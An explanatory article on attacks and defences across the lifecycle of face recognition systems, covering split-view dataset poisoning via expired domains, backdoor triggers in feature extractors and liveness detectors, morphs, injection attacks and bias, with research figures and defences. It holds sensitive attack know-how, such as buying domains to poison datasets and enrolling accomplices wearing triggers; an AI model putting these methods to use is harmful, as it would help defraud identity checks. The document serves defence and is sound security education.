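# Lifecycle security of AI systems: attacks and defences from training data to operation, with face recognition as the example

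## How a face recognition system is built and used, and what can be changed at each stage

Lifecycle security is the protection of an AI system from the collection of its training data until its operator switches it off. Conventional IT security concentrates on the running system, but an AI system is also exposed earlier, because its behaviour depends on its data and training, and people the operator never meets may have influenced both. A defence at one stage often does nothing at another. Locking the server room, for example, does not protect against a fault that was hidden in the model before it arrived.

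Face recognition, the automated recognition of people from images of their faces, is a good example because attackers can target every stage of building and using it. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also uses it as an example, and its *Biometrie als KI-Anwendungsfeld* ("Biometrics as a field of application for AI") centres on a diagram of attacks and defences over the life of a face recognition system. The technology is widely used, and *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*, by the biometrics researcher Busch, lists mobile phones, access control, border crossing and video surveillance among its applications.

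A face recognition system goes through six stages, counting updating and retirement as one. Developers collect images of faces, train models on them and test the result. An operator then enrols people by capturing each person's face and storing a reference of it. In operation, the system compares new images with those references. The operator also updates the system over the years and eventually retires it. The developers and the operator are often different organisations, and the images may come from a third.

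### From camera image to decision

A running face recognition system is a chain of separate programs. In *SoK*, a survey that includes its own experiments, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built 20 such chains to attack, using two face detectors, two liveness checkers and five feature extractors. Their set-up processes an image in five steps.

1. The face detector, a neural network, finds the faces in the camera image. For each face it returns a bounding box and the positions of five landmarks, such as the eyes.
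2. The alignment step is plain image geometry, with no neural network in it. It crops, turns and scales the face until the eyes sit at fixed positions, 30% and 70% of the way across the picture and a third of the way down. This removes differences of pose that have nothing to do with identity.
3. The component for presentation attack detection (PAD), a second neural network, computes a liveness score. If the score points to a printed photo, a screen or a mask, the system rejects the image.
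4. The feature extractor, a third neural network, turns the aligned face, now only 112 by 112 pixels, into an embedding: a list of 512 numbers.
5. The matcher compares this embedding with one or more references in the database and accepts if they are close enough.

Enrolment uses the same first four steps, and the system then stores the embedding. Some systems keep the face image itself as the reference. For a passport, that image is the photo on the document.

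Each step works on the output of the step before it, so an early fault can affect every later step. If the detector misplaces the eyes, for example, the later networks receive crooked faces unlike those they were trained on, and their output can be almost anything. Le Roux and colleagues trained the detectors, the PAD networks and the extractors on three different public datasets. An operator who buys these parts ready-made has at least three supply chains to worry about. In their experiments, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret pattern in the input) in only one of the three networks was often enough to produce false matches at the end of the chain.

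### How the extractor separates people

To train an extractor, developers need many face images labelled by person. During training, the network has an extra last layer that holds one direction in embedding space for each person in the training set. θ is the angle between an image's embedding and the direction of the right person, and φⱼ is the angle between that embedding and the direction of another person j. An ordinary classifier only has to make θ smaller than every φⱼ. This is too weak for recognition, because the embeddings of two people could be very close together on either side of the border between them.

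Large-margin training makes the task harder on purpose. ArcFace, one of three methods of this kind that Le Roux and colleagues used, minimises the following quantity for each image:

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ e^(s·cos φⱼ) ) ]

Here s is a fixed scaling factor and m is the margin, an angle that the formula adds to θ only for the correct person. If m is 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), an image 40 degrees away from its own person's direction is treated as if it were 69 degrees away, and its cosine drops from 0.77 to 0.36. Training therefore keeps moving such an image closer to that direction long after an ordinary classifier would have stopped. As a result, images of the same person end up close together, with gaps between different people. Of the two other methods, CosFace subtracts the margin from the cosine, and SphereFace multiplies the angle by it.

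After training, the developers remove the last layer. The remaining network can turn any face into an embedding, even one that was not in the training set, so an operator can enrol a new person in seconds without retraining the network.

The matcher usually measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system declares a match when the similarity reaches a decision threshold. Some systems instead accept a match when the distance between the embeddings is below a limit. For embeddings of length 1, the two methods are equivalent because the squared distance equals 2 − 2·cos(a, b). A distance limit of 1.2 therefore corresponds to a similarity threshold of 0.28.

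The threshold is a single number in the configuration, chosen by a person rather than learned in training. An insider who can lower it can let more strangers through without changing any of the networks.

### Verification, identification and their errors

In verification (1:1), the user claims an identity and the system compares the new image with the reference stored for that identity. In identification (1:N), the user makes no claim, and the system searches the references of all enrolled people for the most similar one, which must still reach the threshold.

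Two rates measure the matcher's errors, and Busch defines both in the wording of the international standards. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that end in a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that end without one. Many papers use FAR and FRR instead, for false acceptance rate and false rejection rate. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so either rate means little without the other.

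A false match is more likely in a search than in verification, because a search compares one face with every enrolled person. Suppose a system has one million enrolled people and an FMR of one in a million. When it searches for someone who is not enrolled, it makes a million comparisons, and the expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The chance of no false match is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. In verification, the same matcher with the same threshold would accept that person once in a million attempts. To reduce the risk in the search to 1%, the operator would need an FMR of about one in a hundred million, which would cause more false non-matches. This calculation assumes independent comparisons, but relatives resemble each other, so the true figure depends on who is in the database.

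The difference also matters to attackers. In *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems*, a review for the Alan Turing Institute, Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva (2023) distinguish impersonating one chosen victim from impersonating anyone who has access. Each person added to the database helps an attacker with the second aim. Other attackers, whom Busch calls identity concealers, have the opposite aim of not being recognised. For a person on a watchlist who wants the search to miss them, a false non-match is a success.

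Neither matcher rate measures resistance to attack. The FMR covers only strangers who show their own face and make no effort to deceive. An older experiment on irises shows how far the false match rate can differ from the success rate of an attack. *Direct attacks using fake images in iris verification* (Ruiz-Albacete, Tome-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2008) tested a publicly available iris recognition program at two settings, one that accepted 5% of strangers and one that accepted 0.1%. The stricter setting doubled the rejections of genuine users, from 6.19% to 12.71%. The researchers also held paper prints of enrolled users' irises to the sensor. Of these, 73.30% matched at the loose setting and 49.32% at the strict one, so the change that cut accepted strangers fiftyfold cut accepted prints by only a third. The print percentages cover only images in which the software located the iris, which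 it did for 38% of the fakes, so the success rate per print was much lower. The software is old, but the mechanism has not changed. A good picture of the right person is supposed to match, so no threshold can reject it without rejecting the person too.

That job falls to PAD, which has two error rates of its own. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector takes for genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it flags as attacks. Testers compute the APCER separately for each type of attack object, because a detector that stops every paper print may still let silicone masks through. The two untampered PAD networks of Le Roux and colleagues reached 2.8% and 4.5% on a public dataset at the setting where both errors are equal. Both had learned from another part of the same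 dataset, so the figures are no guide to attacks of a new kind. (Le Roux and colleagues write "false acceptance rate" for the errors of the PAD network and of the matcher alike. These are different quantities, and a buyer who reads "FAR" in a data sheet should ask which one the vendor means.)

Either error can turn away a genuine user. If the BPCER is 3%, the FNMR is 2% and the two errors are independent, the system rejects 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 5%, of the people it should admit. This is usually why operators loosen one of the two settings, and loosening either one helps an attacker.

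### Two stores of faces

The people in the training data are normally not the people enrolled. Le Roux and colleagues call this the open-set case and note that much of the earlier research on backdoors instead assumed a fixed list of identities from the training data. Anyone securing an open-set system has to consider two separate stores of faces.

The first store holds the training images. A supplier often keeps it, and the operator may never have seen it. Anyone who changes these images can change how the model behaves towards everybody, at every operator that uses it. The second store holds the references of the enrolled people. A change there typically affects one identity, but anyone who replaces a reference with their own takes over that person's account. Busch names leaked and replaced references as the two dangers for a central store. A leak is hard to repair because a face is more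 or less permanent and can't be reissued like a password.

Developers hold the training images, while references may be stored in a central database, on a phone or in a passport chip. Deleting every reference therefore leaves the training images untouched, and an audit of the training data does not cover the references.

### The BSI scheme

BSI draws the lifecycle from training data on the left to operation, with its reference data, on the right, and marks three families of attack on it.

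BSI places poisoning at the training stage. Poisoning is the manipulation of training data so that the model reacts to inputs in a way its developers did not intend. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model reacts this way only to a trigger known to the attacker. BSI lists methods for detecting manipulated training data as a defence against both. Some protect the integrity of the data cryptographically along the supply chain, while others look for suspicious images through forensic analysis or by interpreting the model. Developers can also generate synthetic faces, which makes them less dependent on outside sources and avoids some of the obstacles that European data protection law creates for using other people's biometric data.

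The scheme lists adversarial examples under operation. These are inputs altered so that an unmodified model gives a wrong output. BSI illustrates them with glasses that have a specially printed frame and a patch on a cap. The defences are detecting manipulated inputs and adversarial training, in which developers add altered inputs to the training data to make the model more robust. Adversarial training happens at an earlier stage than the attack, so an operator who discovers the problem in operation cannot apply it alone.

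The third family is the morph, a single face image blended from several people. BSI places morphs in the reference data and counters them with manipulation detection. It describes the attacker as someone who manipulates stored references, but an attacker doesn't need access to the database. Busch points out that most countries let passport applicants bring their own printed photo, so an applicant can submit a morph as part of a normal application.

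BSI knows of no effective defence against attackers who adapt to the countermeasures, and claims only that the countermeasures make attacks take more effort. It adds that standards that could guarantee a definite level of security were still missing or in preparation. Both statements may be out of date. The page is undated, but it names Arne Schönbohm as BSI's president, an office he left in October 2022, so it seems to be from that year or earlier. Its most outdated claim is that deepfakes still contain artefacts people can perceive. Busch, writing after March 2024, describes detecting deepfakes as a challenge for both human experts and trained algorithms.

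The scheme is incomplete as a checklist. It omits injection attacks, in which false images enter the system behind the camera, as well as the theft of references, anything that can go wrong when an operator updates the system, and the use of a plain photograph held up to the lens. This is probably because the page is about AI, and none of these attacks requires exploiting a weakness peculiar to machine learning. Operators still face them, however, and BSI has dealt with some of them elsewhere. In a joint paper on remote identity proofing, where people prove who they are over a video link, BSI and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI cover both presentation and injection attacks, and warn that ordinary threats to the provider's own IT remain an important hazard.

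### Other ways to sort the same attacks

The best-known older classification of attack points comes from fingerprint research. *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) sorts the security holes of a biometric system into eight possible points of attack. *Enhanced Secure Algorithm for Fingerprint Recognition* (2014) lists them as (1) the sensor, (2) the channel from the sensor to the feature extractor, (3) the feature extractor, (4) the channel from the extractor to the matcher, (5) the matcher, (6) the database, (7) the channel between the database and the matcher, and (8) the channel that carries the decision to the application.

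Ruiz-Albacete and colleagues distinguish point 1 from the other seven attack points. At point 1 the attacker needs no knowledge of the system, and digital protections such as signatures do not help, because the deception happens in front of the sensor. At the other seven points the attacker needs some inside knowledge and mostly physical access to components. The attack at point 2 is an early form of today's injection attack. The attacker replays recorded data on the channel and bypasses the sensor. According to *Security in biometric systems* (2020), this is quite complicated where the sensor and extractor are parts of one physical device. It is easier when the two are separate. If an applicant films themselves with their own laptop and the extractor runs on a distant server, the applicant controls point 2.

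The eight points cover only a finished system, leaving out the training data and the people who supplied the model. The IBM group that proposed them soon added enrolment. *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002) marks points of attack in both the enrolment and authentication systems, but still leaves out training.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST AI 100-2, is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for all kinds of machine learning, including chatbots. It covers data poisoning, evasion (roughly, adversarial examples) and breaches of privacy. It sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). Its terms are more useful than the eight-point map for talking to a model supplier, though the map works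 better for walking through an installation.

Maple and colleagues group attacks by target: what the camera captures, the templates, the model, the hardware, and transmission and storage. They selected 233 papers from some 22,000 search results and found that attacks on the camera and the model dominate. Because this is a count of research papers, it may understate attacks such as database theft, which give researchers little to publish. They also found that some of the most severe threats do not require great technical skill.

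Operators benefit most from knowing who has access, because that determines whom they have to trust and at what point, but none of these schemes puts access first. The table below therefore sorts by stage and by who can reach it. "Insider" means anyone with legitimate access at the operator or a supplier, and "passer-by" means anyone who can step in front of the camera.

| Stage | What it stores or decides | Who can touch it | Attack that follows |
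|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Training images and their identity labels | Data supplier, insider | Poisoning, including images that plant a backdoor |
| Training | The detector, PAD and extractor networks | Model supplier, insider | Backdoor built into a network |
| Testing | Test images, measured error rates, decision thresholds | Model supplier, insider | Flattering test results; a backdoor that stays silent because no test image contains the trigger; a threshold set too low |
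| Enrolment | The link between a name and a reference | Applicant, insider | Morph; enrolment under a false name; enrolment of an accomplice who wears a trigger |
| Operation: in front of the camera | Whether a live person is present, and who it is | Passer-by, applicant in a remote check | Presentation attack; adversarial example worn as an accessory |
| Operation: behind the camera | The image on its way to the detector | Applicant who uses their own device, insider | Injection attack |
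| Operation: reference database and matcher | References, thresholds, match decisions | Insider, outside intruder | Theft or replacement of references; change of a threshold or a decision |
| Updating or retirement | New model versions and settings; old references and backups | Model supplier, insider | Backdoor delivered with an update; weaker settings after a change; theft of references that nobody deleted |

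## Collecting and checking the training data

A feature extractor learns from hundreds of thousands or millions of labelled faces. Few developers can photograph that many people, so for years developers have taken pictures from the web, mostly of celebrities. VGG Face, a dataset from 2015, covers 2.6 million pictures of about 2,000 people. Its publishers distributed only a list of web addresses with the name of the person in each picture, so anyone who wanted the dataset had to download the pictures from the original websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons for publishing datasets this way.

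### Split-view poisoning

The list is fixed at publication, but the websites it points to can still change. Carlini and colleagues call the attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning", because the person who labelled a picture and the developer who later downloads it may see different pictures at the same address.

The easiest way to swap a picture is to buy the domain that hosts it. Website owners only lease their domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can take over the lease. The new owner controls every address under the domain and can return any picture to anyone who downloads the dataset after the purchase, so only earlier copies are safe. The attacker needs no inside knowledge, because the list of image addresses is public, and does not need to know when the victim will download the pictures.

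The researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets once in May and once in August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for 1,000 dollars. Three of the datasets contain faces. The last column is the buyable share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

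| Dataset | Published | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images an attacker would control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 610 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |

This kind of attack only works if people still download the pictures. To check this, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images on those domains and at least half of its requests were for such images. By this strict count, VGG Face had at least three downloads a month and FaceScrub at least seven. The servers returned error messages instead of pictures, so the study did not poison anyone's data.

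They also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found nothing malicious. The closest case was a domain reseller whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. However, the search covered only CC3M and LAION-400M, two datasets of captioned images, so it is still unknown whether anyone has used the attack on the face datasets.

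Earlier experiments that Carlini and colleagues cite planted backdoors or caused chosen errors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could buy control of 0.17% of VGG Face, which is 170 times that share. The comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier experiments did not involve face recognition. The buyer also can't change the names in the list and has to take whatever pictures the cheap domains host. If the 4,400 pictures were spread evenly, the buyer would control about two of the more than a thousand pictures of each person. An attacker could instead look for domains with many pictures of one person, such as an abandoned fan site, but would probably get fewer pictures for the money.

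The attack can work without changing any labels, at least against models that learn from captioned images. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and left the captions unchanged. The model they trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. They did not repeat the experiment with a face recognition model.

*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 face datasets that were once public, 10 of which, including VGG Face, were no longer available from their original publishers. It does not list FaceScrub or PubFig. Withdrawn datasets often remain in use because other people put copies online. Using a copy of the pictures avoids depending on whoever now owns the domains that hosted them, but the user has to trust whoever made the copy. The VGG Face list never included hashes of the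 pictures, so nobody can use it to check a copy. Anyone buying a model should ask which copy the supplier used, and when and where the supplier got it.

### Checks on a dataset and what they miss

The direct defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. The publisher computes a hash for each picture at the time of labelling and adds it to the list. The downloader computes the hashes again and discards every picture whose hash doesn't match.

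Hashes help only if the downloader checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig both came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, they found that only one per dataset verified them, and the one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate program. The hashes also need to cover the images themselves. The publishers of LAION-5B, another captioned dataset, released hashes of only the addresses and captions, which do not protect the images.

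Strict hash checking also rejects harmless pictures, because a website that resizes or re-encodes a picture changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the hashes of the originals from 2018. Requiring a match would have discarded 62% of the surviving pictures, most of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more pictures, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that still passes. A better solution is to download the pictures once, hash them immediately and train only from this fixed copy.

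A hash doesn't help if the picture was already bad when the hash was computed. The publishers of COYO-700M, a dataset of captioned images, took almost a year to collect it. On the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than 1,000 dollars in total. Hashes computed that day could therefore have been computed from an attacker's pictures. Fixed copies have a similar weakness if outsiders can predict when they will be made. Wikipedia's snapshots follow a known schedule, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could affect 6.5% of English articles.

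Anyone who can replace the list can replace the hashes in it too. Signed provenance closes this gap. The publisher signs the list with a secret key, and every company that later crops, relabels or filters the pictures signs its own output, so a developer can trace each picture back to its source. Carlini and colleagues also suggest recording the lists in a public log, like those for website certificates, so nobody can quietly give one customer a different list. A signature shows who vouches for the data, but it does not show that the data is good, because a careless supplier can also produce a valid signature.

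Hashes and signatures don't verify what the pictures show, so the developer also has to look for duplicates and wrong labels, usually with another face recognition model. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, compare datasets using two measures that can also guide cleaning. One is the average cosine similarity between the pictures filed under one name. The other is the share of people whose average embedding has a similarity below 0.4 to everyone else's. A picture whose embedding is far from the others under its name is probably of someone else, and two names with nearly identical average embeddings may belong to the same person. Such mistakes are common, and *Beyond Real Faces* notes that even Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set, has some.

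Cleaning catches crude poisoning, such as a stranger's face under a victim's name. Removing duplicates also prevents an attacker from giving one picture extra weight by repeating it. But a picture of the right person wearing a trigger has the right label and may pass. The model used for cleaning should come from a different source than the data, or it could have learned the same backdoor. Even without a backdoor, it makes mistakes on faces that are distorted, partly covered or turned far to the side, as Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) observed in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*. Strict cleaning therefore tends to remove difficult pictures, which the extractor needs in order to work with real cameras.

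The last check is a forensic search for manipulated images, for example for a patch whose noise or compression differs from the rest of the picture. BSI recommends forensic methods but gives no detection rates. These methods cannot detect a trigger that an accomplice wears as a real object in front of an ordinary camera, because the image has not been edited. Images on the web also often change for harmless reasons, so a change alone does not indicate an attack. Between the release of LAION-400M in November 2021 and August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images changed noticeably, yet Carlini and colleagues found nothing malicious on the few thousand domains they sampled.

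Suppose a forensic detector finds 90% of manipulated pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a copy of VGG Face with 4,400 poisoned pictures, it would flag about 30,000 pictures, of which about 4,000 would be poisoned. A developer could delete all the flagged pictures without inspecting them, because losing about 1% of the data is acceptable. But about 440 poisoned pictures would remain. That is 0.017% of the dataset, or 17 times the share that was enough in some of the earlier experiments.

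### Synthetic training faces

Developers can avoid many of these problems by training on generated images instead of photographs. A generator, a neural network that produces images, can make about fifty pictures of each of thousands of fictional people. Outsiders then can't swap a picture through an expired domain, and the developer needs far fewer pictures of real people.

By some comparisons, models trained on synthetic pictures are now almost as accurate as those trained on real photographs. *Beyond Real Faces* collected published results for models trained on about 500,000 pictures and averaged them over five standard tests. Models trained on CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real photographs, reached 94.70%. Those trained on the best synthetic dataset, VariFace, reached 94.11%, and those trained on SynFace, from 2021, only 67.89%. More pictures can make up the difference. Wu and colleagues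 trained on 12 million synthetic pictures and reached 94.93%, slightly more than the 94.79% they report for CASIA-WebFace.

But CASIA-WebFace dates from 2014 and is small. In *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025), a model trained on WebFace4M, which has four million real photographs, reached 97.28% accuracy. A model trained on Arc2Face, the best synthetic dataset, reached 95.99%, so it made almost 50% more errors. These tests are also too small for a security decision. Each has 6,000 or 7,000 pairs of pictures, and only half of the pairs show different people, which is too few to distinguish a false match rate of one in ten thousand from one in a million.

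Models trained on synthetic faces are particularly weak at telling lookalikes apart. Wu and colleagues tested models on identical twins, and only one of 11 synthetic datasets produced a model that did better than guessing. They blame the way generators define a new person. Their own method accepts an invented person only if that person's embedding has a cosine similarity of at most 0.3 to the others, so a model trained on the data never has to learn to separate two people who look almost the same. Synthetic data also has its own labelling errors, because the images generated for one invented person sometimes look like different people, even of different apparent sex or race.

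The generator also had to learn from real faces. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* traces nine synthetic datasets to their sources and finds two routes by which data from real people enters them. The first is the photographs used to train the generator. The second is the source of the identities, often a face recognition model trained on millions of real faces. CemiFace, for example, depends on CASIA-WebFace through the first route and WebFace4M through the second. An attacker who poisons either dataset might also affect the synthetic faces, though the study examined privacy and did not test this.

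Face recognition systems can be trained without web photographs, but they are less accurate. Microsoft built DigiFace-1M from scans of 511 people who had agreed to it. The pictures look artificial, and training on them gave an average accuracy of only 83.45% in the comparison of equally large datasets. A later dataset, Digi2Real, makes these faces more realistic and reaches 88.13%, but its generator was trained on about 42 million real photographs.

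Some synthetic datasets reproduce real people too closely. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) reported that several contain faces very close to photographs from the generator's training data. Researchers usually measure this by finding the real photograph most similar to each synthetic picture and counting the picture as a leak if the similarity exceeds a recognition threshold. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* shows that this method overcounts leaks. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it counted all or nearly all pictures in every synthetic dataset tested as leaks from CASIA-WebFace, even when neither the generator nor the identity source had used CASIA-WebFace. At that rate, comparing one picture with 494,000 photographs should produce hundreds of matches by chance.

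The researchers propose a fairer measure, which they call Scaled Overlap:

SO = 100 · ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

Here f_S is the distribution of the similarity x between each synthetic face and the closest real one. F_R(x) is the share of real faces whose closest match among other real people is less similar than x. SO is the chance, in percent, that a random synthetic face is more similar to its closest real face than a random real face is to its closest match among other real people. A value of 50 means synthetic faces are as close to real people as real people are to each other, and a value above 50 indicates a leak.

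When the researchers averaged the pictures of each person before comparing, six of the nine datasets stayed below 50. IDNet scored 57.1, SFace2 68.5 and CemiFace 93.3. In CemiFace, five of the 55 pictures of each supposedly invented person were copies of a real photograph. Without the copies, the score was still 89. Such copying is a poisoning risk as well as a privacy risk, because a manipulated source photograph could have entered the "synthetic" dataset unchanged. A developer should therefore search synthetic data for duplicates and real faces, and ask for the same proof of origin for the generator's data as for photographs.

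### Groups missing from the data

A dataset can create a weakness even if no one has tampered with it. According to BSI, a model performs worse, perhaps much worse, for groups that the training data does not cover well, and developers should pay particular attention to age, gender and origin. In July 2025, BSI published a white paper that treats bias as a security problem as well as a fairness problem. In one of its examples, as summarised by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, a biometric access control system may fail to recognise people of a certain ethnicity and wrongly refuse or grant them access. The paper also describes bias as something attackers can exploit.

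Large-margin training separates only the people in the training data, so if that data includes few members of a group, the extractor learns little about what distinguishes them. Their embeddings are then likely to lie closer together, but the system applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million for most people but 50 times higher within such a group. If 1,000 members of the group are enrolled, a member who is not enrolled has about a 5% chance of matching one of them in a search, compared with 0.1% for a group of the same size at the normal rate. An attacker who knows this can recruit an accomplice from the affected group, and the problem will hardly show in the average false match rate on the data sheet.

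The weakness can also spread to everyone else, if the operator lowers the threshold because the system often rejects genuine users from one group.

CADE's *Germany’s cybersecurity agency warns of hidden dangers in biased AI systems* reports that BSI advises developers to examine samples and statistics of the data and then test the model with fairness measures such as equalised odds. For a matcher, equalised odds means the same false match rate and false non-match rate in every group. BSI prefers correcting the data and the training over correcting the finished model's output, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published white paper on bias*. This makes sense for face recognition because a separate threshold for each group would require the system to guess the group first, and an attacker could try to influence the guess.

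Developers can generate as many synthetic faces of each demographic group as they need, but the evidence that this reduces bias is mixed. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey, reports that synthetic data helps reduce demographic bias, citing a series of competitions. But Wu and colleagues found that accuracy differed more between demographic groups in models trained on synthetic faces than in models trained on real ones. Equal numbers of synthetic faces are evidently not enough, and a developer has to measure the error rates on real people from each group.

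### Legal limits on gathering faces

Strict rules on biometric data, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Biometric Information Privacy Act in the US state of Illinois, make it hard to add photographs of the missing groups. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* that researchers who collect such data typically need explicit informed consent and approval from an ethics committee, and that many datasets can't be passed on once privacy or consent requirements change. Taking photographs from the web without asking the people in them conflicts with these rules, and the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV now warn researchers against using withdrawn datasets.

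These limits also make the data harder to secure. The best protection against split-view poisoning is a fixed copy of the pictures, but privacy and copyright are among the reasons publishers release only web addresses. Once publishers withdraw a dataset, its users may turn to copies of uncertain origin. A developer who holds a lawful copy must be able to delete a person's pictures and still check the rest. A single hash for the whole archive would no longer match after the first deletion. If the developer instead hashes each picture separately, signs a new list of hashes after each deletion, and records what was deleted and why, an auditor can distinguish a lawful deletion from tampering.

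## Training a model or accepting one trained by others

Checking the training data does not guarantee a clean model. Many operators receive only the finished weights, the millions of numbers set by training, and anyone who trained the network or handled the file could have planted a backdoor. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) list four ways a backdoor can enter a model: a third party's computers used for training, a dataset with outside contributors, a ready-made model that the developer only adapts, and a malicious member of the development team. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any training. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes simple changes to a network's weights that make it err only on chosen people, and inspecting the training images would not reveal these changes.

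### How a network learns a backdoor

To plant a backdoor through the data, an attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small patch, and one name in the dataset. The attacker then adds the patch to pictures of many different people and labels them all with that name. Large-margin training moves each image towards the direction for its label, and the patch is the only thing these pictures have in common. The network can therefore reduce its error only by giving the patch more weight than the face. Other pictures of the same people, without the patch, keep their correct names, so the network still learns to tell faces apart and its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes.

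A check for wrong labels can catch this version, but an attacker can avoid the check by adding the patch only to pictures that already carry the chosen name. Le Roux and colleagues tried both versions on MobileFaceNet, a small feature extractor. With changed labels, the network matched every pair of different people when both wore the patch, in each of seven test sets. With correct labels, it matched only 0.1% to 3.5% of these pairs, probably because it could already recognise the person without relying on the patch. But a mask-like trigger reached 100% even with correct labels, so cleaning the labels stops only some triggers.

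Poisoned pictures can also look normal. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki attacked the PAD network instead of the extractor. They took one picture of a face shown on a screen and embedded its features, almost invisibly, in training pictures of live people. When they replaced half of the live pictures with these altered ones in one test, the network accepted the screen picture almost every time, while its ordinary error rate hardly changed. In another test, one of two PAD networks resisted the attack and the other failed almost completely. Only a data supplier or an insider could realistically replace half of the live pictures.

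### Why attacks on fixed lists do not carry over

Most earlier research studied attacks on classifiers with one output for each person in the training data. If such a classifier learns to output "Alice" whenever it receives the trigger, and Alice is allowed to enter the building, anyone with the trigger can enter.

An open-set system has no output for Alice, because the developers have removed the layer with the names. The trigger still moves a face to the region of embedding space where the model maps Alice's pictures. But if Alice is not enrolled, that region contains no reference for her, and the face matches nobody.

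Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found in tests that attacks designed for classifiers work in simple classification but perform poorly in open-set recognition. They then designed a training loss that makes a backdoor work in open-set recognition. One part of the loss keeps the embeddings normal when there is no trigger, and the other produces the malicious behaviour when there is one. An attacker has to control the training to use this loss, so it mainly endangers operators who buy finished models.

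Le Roux and colleagues later showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. They used large-margin training, which pulls together all images with the same label, including those with the trigger. This probably explains why ordinary poisoning worked in their tests but not in those by Voth and colleagues. The later result matters more to operators because large-margin training is now common.

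### Whom the attacker can match

In a One-to-One attack, the network matches a particular attacker wearing the trigger to one chosen victim. Unnervik and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson. The distance between their embeddings is normally 1.32, far above the example's limit of 0.25 for a match, but it drops to 0.19 when Lee's picture contains the trigger. Pictures of both people have to be in the training data, so the attacker must know who the victim will be before training starts. In their tests, a large checkerboard trigger worked in 98.7% of cases on average. A small square averaged 39.4%, and its results varied widely between trained networks.

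An All-to-One attack needs an accomplice instead of a known victim. An insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and the system stores a reference in the region that the backdoor has reserved. After that, anyone who wears the same trigger matches the insider. The attacker doesn't need to know during training who will use the system or where. Le Roux and colleagues reached success rates of up to 100% on the extractor alone.

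A Master Face attack would be worse, because a person with the trigger would match many enrolled people without an insider's help. Le Roux and colleagues tried to plant one by adding the trigger to pictures and shuffling their labels at random, so that the model would learn to associate the trigger with everyone. The attack mostly failed. Its highest average success rate was 15.2%, for a faint pattern spread over the whole face, while patches reached at most 9.4%. The weakest extractor was the most vulnerable.

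A likely reason is that large-margin training places different people's embeddings far apart, often nearly at right angles. If N embeddings are at right angles to each other, a single embedding equally close to all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/√N to each. At a threshold of 0.28, it can therefore match at most 12 people, however many are enrolled. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, and an extractor that separates people badly leaves more room for such an attack.

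An older experiment shows that the limit depends on the design of the matcher. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes an attack on a network that decides whether two face images show the same person. The attacker trained the network to report a match whenever one of the images showed a certain face. Poisoning 1% of the data gave a success rate above 90%, and accuracy on clean images was still 94%. However, the attacker designed and trained the whole network.

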